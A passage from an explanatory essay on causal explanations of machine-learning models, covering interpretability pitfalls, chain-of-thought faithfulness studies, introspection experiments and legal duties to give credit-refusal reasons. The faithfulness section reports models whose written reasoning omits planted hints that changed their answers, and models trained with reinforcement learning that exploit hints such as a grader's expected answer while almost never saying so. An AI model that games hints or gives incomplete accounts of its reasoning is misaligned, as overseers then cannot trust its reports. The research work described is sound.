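Joshi and colleagues report that labels can score highly even for random structure. They also describe cases in which a probe predicts a property accurately, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. Bau and colleagues, cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), did change a network's behaviour by manipulating units that matched recognisable concepts. A label therefore needs two tests, one of what activates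 the unit and one of what the unit affects.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made very many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would succeed by luck.

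*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases from machine learning. Saliency maps, probes, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. So have sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few active features.

In one of the paper's tests, probes trained on BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did much better than chance at every layer. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. At every layer, the results for the trained model were statistically indistinguishable from those for the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, they did better on the trained model than on the random copies only at the middle layers.

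The probes detect real information, but much of it is already present in the words, and random layers preserve it. Finding it in a trained network therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it. Comparing the trained network with copies that have random weights distinguishes what the network learned from what was already in the words. This comparison should be a routine check for any claim about what a network has learned.

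### Too many explanations

Methods can produce doubtful explanations by chance, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the deeper problem is identifiability, because several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well.

Underspecification occurs when the evidence is too limited, or the permitted explanations too flexible, to rule out rival explanations. For example, the lender's records fit a rule about postcodes as well as one about late payments. Overdetermination occurs when the network really contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, like units A and B. The paper recommends restricting the permitted explanations to address underspecification and making more targeted interventions to address overdetermination.

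It also proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate model that answers a stated set of causal queries. A query might be what the network would output if someone set unit A to 1. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))],

where C is the network together with the inputs of interest, q is a query drawn from the stated set, q(C) is the true answer, Sₑ(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the difference between them. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted candidates has the lowest error.

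Suppose the only query is what the network outputs for each applicant. Then the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have an error of 0. Now suppose the queries also cover what the network outputs when someone sets each unit to 1. If someone sets A to 1 in Cara's run, the network refuses her, but the circuit {B} predicts that it will approve her, since A is not part of that circuit. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when someone sets B to 1. Only {A, B} still has an error of 0.

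This proposal is sensible because people can choose which questions an explanation must answer, but not which answers count as correct. Ana needs a surrogate that correctly predicts the effects of changes to her application, while an engineer needs one that does so for changes to the units. Researchers could still choose queries that favour the explanation they prefer, but they would have to say which queries they chose. Removing queries does not help to single out an explanation, since it can only let more candidates reach an error of 0. A practical difficulty remains, because in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

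### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They listed the parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, then listed the logic gates that each unit in those parts could represent.
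- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables under every interchange intervention.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each of the two algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

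Some of these explanations are easier to separate than the totals suggest. In a circuit from a similar network, one early unit represents "the inputs are not both 1" and another represents "neither input is 1". Two interpretations differ only about a later unit. Under one, it is on if either early unit is on, and under the other, it copies the first early unit. They disagree only if the second early unit is on and the first is off, which no input can produce. A researcher could set the two units to those values by hand to see which interpretation is right. But the 159 mappings had already passed the interchange interventions, so tests of that kind do not remove the problem.

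Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These cases are less alarming than the dead salmon, because a random network that really computes XOR must do so by some steps, and an explanation that describes those steps is legitimate. The problem is again too many candidate explanations.

They suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This answer is fair for many purposes, but it is not enough for someone who claims to have found the algorithm that the network uses.

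### When the map does the work

The alignment between an algorithm and a network may also be too flexible. Researchers often search for it by training an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. They train the map so that the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's.

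Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- each layer gives different activations for different inputs;
- at each layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
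- the network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task correctly.

If a layer still contains full information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the map can produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's output. The map then does the calculation that the explanation attributes to the network.

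Sutter and colleagues' experiments did not need the last assumption. In one task, the model reads a sentence about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, in which Kristi gives something away, and must name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a different task, comparing pairs of numerical inputs, this accuracy was over 80 per cent for a small random network.

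Two further results show how to make the test more informative. With a linear map, the accuracy for the largest model followed the model's own ability much more closely as training progressed. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the map's training, even the complicated map did badly, apparently because it had learned how to produce the right answers for particular names.

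Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks store information. A linear map is a reasonable choice if evidence suggests the network stores the relevant information linearly. But some networks store information in other ways, and there is no agreed way to decide how complicated a map may be. At the least, researchers should test a map on new kinds of input and on random networks before they conclude that the original network uses the algorithm.

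### Relevance and role

Even a successful intervention may not reveal what a component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs).

The lender's model refuses anyone whose total is 1 or more. Setting Ana's total to 0 or raising the threshold to 2 makes the model approve her, so both the total and the threshold are causally relevant to her refusal. Only the total, however, records her problems. For Ben, whose total is 2, setting the total to 0 makes the model approve him, but raising the threshold to 2 does not.

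The rest of the system can also react to an intervention. In an example from Hu and colleagues, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but finches with permanent damage to the same region recover their singing. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Similarly, when researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

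Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later values should change and which should stay the same. This is a stricter test than looking for any change in the output. It also fits the internal-path version of the criterion better, because an engineer can know that a component matters without knowing which step it carries out.

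### When an intervention answers the question

To answer a local why-question, we have to intervene in the run that produced the output. An average effect over many inputs is not enough, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. The source input should also be one for which the model produces the foil. To explain why the model refused Ana rather than approving her, we can copy the total from Cara, whom the model approved. Copying Ben's total would leave the refusal in place, so it would not help explain that contrast.

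If changing one component has no effect, the researcher should also try changing several together. In the network that stores late payments twice, the right answer to Ana's question is that units A and B both recorded her late payments and either was enough.

Answering a global why-question requires interventions across all the inputs the question covers. The lender's model can receive only eight different applications, so an engineer could swap the total between all 64 ordered pairs. The output would always follow the total from the source, which is strong evidence that the model bases its decisions on the total. With a large network, the engineer can test only a sample. The sample should include inputs unlike those that led to the explanation, and the engineer should test rival explanations the same way.

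One swap between Ana and Cara is enough to show that Ana's refusal depended on her total. It cannot show how the model treats debt. Neither of them has any, so the result would be the same if the model ignored debt.

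## When a language model explains itself

In all the methods so far, someone other than the model has to find the explanation, by changing inputs, fitting a surrogate or patching activations. People can ask a language model directly. Suppose the lender uses a language model to decide on applications, and it refuses Ana. When she asks why, it replies that she had late payments. Even if that is the true reason, the reply could be a guess, because the model learned to write from text in which lenders often give late payments as a reason for refusing people. It might have written the same reply whatever had led to its decision. The source version of the causal-connection criterion therefore matters most here.

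Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of an explanation that fails the requirement of a causal connection. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think the whole account most likely imitates how human writers describe their work.

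### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The model may draw on values it computed while answering, but it could also write a plausible explanation from the question and the answer alone, as any reader of the conversation could.

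Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The model computes its answer from text that includes the written reasoning, so that reasoning can be a cause of the answer.

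The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not be a cause of that answer. The question can also affect the answer directly, so the model might give the same answer whatever reasoning it had written. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it and adding mistakes to it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the reasoning's influence on the answer varied a lot from task to task. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no influence, because the question and the reasoning might each have been enough to produce it, as with Ben's two problems.

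Even if the answer does depend on the reasoning, the reasoning may leave out whatever made the model reason that way.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for such omissions in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the correct option's position followed a pattern. According to Young, these features changed the models' answers to difficult reasoning problems, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the features.

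In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the test on two reasoning models, inserting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

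Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. It worked like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong answers at random, and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases only, have another language model judge whether the reasoning relies on the hint.

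The experiment used 498 questions and six types of hint, and its 41,832 runs produced 10,276 answers influenced by the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these answers. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

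Young also used a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only moved the hinted answer to the top of the list.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
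| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two figures for the professor differ so much because reasoning can mention the professor's opinion without relying on it. The reasoning might mention the opinion, work through the problem, and present the hinted answer as the model's own conclusion. The second method would accept that reasoning, while Sonnet 4 could reject it.

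Such choices make studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that written reasoning has become more reliable.

People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress it in their answers, but "suppress" may be too strong, because a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a related analysis,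 found that in 11.8 per cent of the influenced cases the model mentioned the hint in neither place.

Planting a hint is an intervention on the input, so comparing the two runs gives good evidence of what the answer depended on. The evidence isn't perfect, because any change to a prompt can change the answer when another answer was almost as likely. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint.

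But a high score shows only that the stated reasons are accurate. The score counts only answers that the hint influenced, so a model that always cited the hint would score 100 per cent, even if it also cited hints that had made no difference. To test what produces these statements, researchers would also have to check that the model cites the hint less often when the hint didn't change its answer.

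*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting reasons into a model's own chain of thought, such as that it should leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The planted reasons changed the outputs, but the models did not disclose them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unstated biases and plainly illogical shortcuts with ordinary prompts, where no influence had been planted. Reasoning models did better than others but still had these faults.

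### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's reasoning can leave out a hint without misdescribing anything. A short text cannot mention everything that influenced a large network, so they think many of these omissions make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful.

They tested three small models with hints, and at least 80 per cent of the influenced cases failed to mention the hint. They then measured whether the reasoning had affected the answer anyway. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. The "old" reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the "new" reasoning is what it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. The hint's influence has two parts:

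direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 when the model is given no hint and the reasoning it wrote without one. If adding the hint alone raises this to 0.4, the direct effect is 0.3. If only the reasoning is replaced, with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint, and the probability rises to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4. For the hint about a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for every model and every set of questions, which means that some of the hint's influence came through the reasoning even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

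This shows that such reasoning sometimes affects the model's answer, but it doesn't make the reasoning a good explanation of the switch. An explanation of why the model chose C without the hint but B with it has to cite a difference between the two runs, and the hint is the only difference the experimenter made. An explanation that omits the hint is like one that cites a woman's low income but not the effect of her race.

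Zaman and Srivastava also generated many answers to each question and looked at those that followed the hint. If c out of n such answers mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers does so is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for one model at k = 16, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in metadata or in visual marks beside an option, it hardly rose at all. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning reflects the hint every time but puts it into words only sometimes.

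The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its answers would have a probability of about 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Ana gets one explanation, so the relevant measure for her is how often a single explanation includes the factor that changed the outcome.

### Reports of internal states

Anyone can read a hint in the prompt, so researchers can test the source of a report more directly by asking about something that only the model's internal state could reveal. Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. Gemini's account of its poem does not meet this definition.

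Their example of a report that can pass concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The model cannot read the setting. When they set the temperature low and asked Gemini to estimate it, Gemini inferred that it was low from its own consistent, unsurprising replies. With the same prompt and a high temperature, Gemini gave no accurate answer. A model that always answered "low" would also be right some of the time, so a report is evidence of a causal link only if it changes with the setting.

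Even then, the link runs through the text the model has produced, and another reader could make the same inference from that text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard with four conditions:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
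3. This influence is internal and does not pass through the model's earlier outputs.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in that state before or while it reports it, instead of merely turning the state into words.

The temperature report fails the third condition. The fourth condition excludes a model that completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" because it has a strong tendency to write that word.

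Lindsey's main experiment inserts a known concept into the model and asks about it:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer for the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
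3. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before writing the word itself, and then names it correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in these tests, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with injections at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make it answer "yes" more often. Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

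Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary why-question. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model's next turn described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the next turn described the word as intentional. The explanation therefore depended on an earlier internal state. But Lindsey had inserted the word both times, so the second explanation was false. The model's error is like that of the tool that traced Ana's refusal but swapped the labels of L and H.

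### Replications and challenges

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found a simpler explanation for some successes of this kind. A model seemed to detect strong injections in an early layer with 97 per cent accuracy, but the injections had pushed it towards answering "yes" to every yes-or-no question.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither reported one when there had been no injection. At many layers, however, the models were as likely to report that researchers had injected a thought into a different model as into themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands 29 per cent of the time, although it reported injected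 thoughts more often.

The models were much worse at naming the thought, getting it right in only about 13 or 14 per cent of replies at the best layers. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Writing the concept's name earlier in the conversation helped the models name the thought more than it helped them detect it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They compare this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves, in which people notice that something has happened but make up what it was. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, one sentence can contain both a report with the right source ("I notice an injected thought") and a guess ("it is about apples").

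*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this division. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injected thought and naming it relied on largely different parts of the network. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Training on pairs of better and worse responses taught models to tell the two cases apart, but training them to imitate good responses did not. Removing the internal direction that makes the assistant refuse requests raised correct detections from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false ones from zero to 7.3 per cent.

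So when a model denies noticing anything, this may reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself. The answer also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection earlier in the conversation raised the probability of answering "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but accuracy reached 84 per cent with other prompts.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that a model cannot solve through a general tendency to answer "yes". The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". The text was the same every time, and they scored only the first token of the reply.

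| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The results somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. They also traced how the models produced their answers. One group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers redirected those later heads' attention to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead.

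This is strong evidence for the source version, since the reports follow an internal change that no reader of the text could detect, and the researchers could alter the reports by intervening between that change and the output. But the model was asked where someone had disturbed the network, and a model that can answer that might still be unable to explain why it refused Ana.

### Training models to explain themselves

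Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach models to explain themselves. They ran a model with and without a hint, then used the results to train a copy to predict whether removing the hint would change the original's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The original model stayed fixed. They trained other copies to predict the results of activation patching and to describe internal features in words.

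The score for the first two tasks is the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the experimental result. Here Qwen3-8B is the model whose behaviour is being explained.

| Who predicts | Removing a hint | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9 | 5.0 |

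This is a better test than counting how often a model mentions influential hints, because the hint made no difference in roughly half the cases and a model that always blamed it would score poorly. Llama also stands in for an outside observer who has studied many examples of Qwen's behaviour. The copy did much better, which suggests it used something it shared with the original.

That advantage seems to come from similarity, because close relatives of a Llama model described its features about as well as its own copy did. The copy has learned from the original's behaviour but has no access to the run it explains. For hints, it receives only the prompt. If the lender retrained the original, the copy would keep describing the old version.

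### "How do you usually decide?"

The experiments so far concern single answers or single disturbances. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, put a global question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. In one case, "Macbeth" was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character they drew five random weights ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character always preferred the option with the higher total

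Σ ωᵢoᵢ,

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Train the models further on 50 of each character's choices, without ever showing them the weights.
2. Have the models make 50 new choices for each character, and estimate from these the weights they are really using.
3. In separate conversations, ask the models how heavily they weigh each attribute.
4. Calculate the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones.

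The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. The models also could not have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to about 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not taught the models, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result the researchers know of for people is about 0.80.

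These are useful answers to a global question, though even with a correlation of 0.75 they can be seriously wrong about individual attributes. An auditor could learn from a good report roughly what the model tends to favour, then check it against the model's choices, as the researchers did.

The experiment shows that the models' reports were accurate, but not that the models produced them by looking inward, and Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that they did. Training on the choices might have produced two separate habits, one of choosing flats with high ceilings and another of describing high ceilings as important. The choices and the reports would then match because training caused both. Testing this would require intervening on a model's activations after training to change how heavily it weighs ceiling height, then checking whether its reports change along with its choices.

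## Should every explanation have to meet the criterion?

Whether an explanation should have to meet the causal-connection criterion depends largely on what people want to do with it. An auditor, for example, could make good use of GPT-4o's reports about its own preferences even if separate processes produced its reports and its choices.

### Repair, contest, predict

Suppose the lender notices that its model refuses everyone in the marked postcodes and wants to repair the model. Going by the "P or H" rule, which fits every record, the lender would delete postcodes from the application form. That would not change any decisions, because the model already gives postcodes a weight of 0. An engineer looking for a fault inside the program also needs the internal-path version of the criterion, since two programs can give the same outputs and have faults in different places.

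Suppose a clerk recorded Ana's late payments by mistake. To contest the refusal, she has to show that the lender relied on a false record. If the lender tells her the reason was her postcode, she will check an entry that is correct and made no difference to the decision. Someone who suspects discrimination needs the real reason even more, because the complaint would be about that reason.

To predict the model's behaviour in new conditions, an explanation must also cite what the model really depends on. Suppose the lender starts work in a town where late payments, high debt and marked postcodes are independent and each apply to half the applicants. The "P or H" rule would wrongly predict the model's decision for a quarter of them. Karimi gives a general reason to expect this. A change in circumstances usually alters only one causal mechanism, so an explanation that cites the mechanisms is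 more likely to remain correct than one that cites correlations. In the new town, different people pay late, but the model still responds to late payments.

These arguments do not apply to someone who only wants to predict decisions about the same population. For the lender's existing applicants, the postcode rule is never wrong. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, as long as nobody intends to intervene.

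### Legal duties to give reasons

Some laws explicitly require real reasons. Under Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In April 2026 the CFPB (2026) amended Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact (policies that are neutral on paper but harm one group more than another), on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. It did not list the rule about reasons among the subjects of the amendments.

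This requirement is local and, in some respects, demanding. If a scoring system counts the age of an applicant's car and this was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it and may not substitute a more plausible reason, even if the applicant cannot see how her car relates to her credit. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

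A lender with a scoring system may choose the reasons it gives for a rejection in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points are furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Another is to make the same comparison with the average for all applicants.

| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 15 |
| Average for people who just passed | 30 | 30 |
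| Average for all applicants | 40 | 22 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on income and 15 behind on savings, so savings is the main reason she was refused. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points behind on income and 7 behind on savings, so income is the main reason. Both answers cite factors that lowered her score, but the first comes closer to answering her question of why the lender refused her rather than approving her.

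If each of Ana's problems takes a point off her score, both methods select her late payments. Neither can select her postcode, since everyone gets 0 points for it. For Ben, both methods select late payments and high debt.

The order of steps can also affect what a lender must disclose. If a lender refuses someone automatically because of one factor, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that factor. If it scores applications first and then has a person review them, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. On a natural reading, a lender whose program checks late payments first should give Ben only that reason, while the lender in the original example should give him both. The two programs make the same decision about every possible applicant, so this rule requires more than the input-dependence version of the criterion. Following it would not help Ben much, because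 he has to fix both problems either way.

European law requires companies to disclose more of the rule. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. In case C-203/22, the court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". She must be able to understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used and how.

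The word "actually" mattered in this case. The Austrian court that referred it had found signs that the company's information was wrong, since it implied that the customer's credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that giving the customer an algorithm would not be enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to Wachter and colleagues' format. Her question is local, but an answer that includes the principles must also describe part of the global rule.

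A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The court or regulator can then compare the explanation with the real procedure, even if the customer cannot.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision that seriously affects someone relies on certain high-risk systems. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This requirement is again mainly local. A description of a role the system did not play would hardly satisfy it, although the article does not use the words "actually applied".

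### Karimi's proof

Laws can demand true reasons without settling whether every explanation must be causal. Karimi tries to prove that it must. He considers six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms function?
5. Why did it make a specific decision?
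6. Why would the decision have been different with another input?

He argues that the true structural causal model of the system is sufficient and necessary for answering all six. Sufficiency is easy to accept, since anyone with all the variables and equations can calculate what normally happens, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case.

Necessity is more surprising until we look at the definitions. Write M for the true causal model, N for a different one, and Q(M) for the answer that M gives to question Q. The argument then takes three steps:

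1. By definition, the correct and complete answer to each question Q is Q(M).
2. By assumption, if N differs from M, then Q(N) differs from Q(M) for at least one of the six questions.
3. Therefore N gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one question.

The conclusion adds almost nothing to the first two steps. Someone who thinks a good answer need not match the causal model will reject step 1, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

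Karimi denies that the result is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the predictor with the lowest error achievable on a given problem. Researchers almost never have it, but it defines the limit they are trying to approach. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, because a field that cannot agree on how to judge explanations would benefit from a clear target, and he is right that a method's success is hard to measure without one. However, his case then rests on the usefulness of the definition, not on the theorem.

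The theorem shows only that a false model must answer at least one question wrongly, and that need not be the question Ana has. For example, the rule "refuse if L = 1, and approve otherwise" is a false model of the lender's system because it ignores debt. Yet it correctly implies that the system refused Ana because of her late payments and would have approved her without them. It is wrong only about people whose sole problem is debt.

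Karimi's theorem rules out too much when applied to a large network. The network's full computation graph is already a true causal model, but nobody can read it. Any readable version will differ from it somewhere and, by the theorem, must then fail on at least one question. Karimi still recommends simplified causal models, because exact ones are impractical, and says that how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on the person's objective. It would be more useful to decide which answers an explanation must get right and then test those.

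### Whether the truth is available

Páez thinks we should stop requiring explanations of a deep network's outputs to be true, because nobody can give one that is. One of his arguments is that nobody can verify which parameters the hidden layers used, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This argument does not apply to the lender, which has the parameters on file.

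An outsider cannot read that file, but Páez's conclusion does not follow for outsiders either, because he combines two ways in which models can be equivalent:

- **Same outputs for every input.** Exchanging two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the function. "Without late payments, the model would have approved you" is then true of every version or of none.
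- **Similar accuracy.** Two models can make equally few mistakes and still treat Ana differently. Running the model on her application with L set to 0 settles whether the claim is true of the one the lender used.

Ana does not need to know the parameters in either case. Someone has to check that the lender tests the model it actually used, but an inspector can do that. An outsider without access to the file, however, has trouble verifying claims about internal steps.

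Páez's better argument is that even if we can see every parameter, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, and nobody can follow the result through millions of operations. But an explanation can be true without being complete. The sentence about Ana's late payments would be just as short and easy to check if the lender's model had a billion parameters.

Páez proposes judging understanding by success instead of truth. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but does not understand why, because she does not know how the greenhouse effect connects the two. On this view, a person understands a system if she can use what she knows, for instance to predict what would happen if something were different, or to repair the system, profit from it or game it. Researchers can test such abilities, and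 the standards for understanding vary with the context. Seventeenth-century physicists, for example, thought only contact forces were intelligible, whereas physicists in the eighteenth century accepted gravity acting at a distance.

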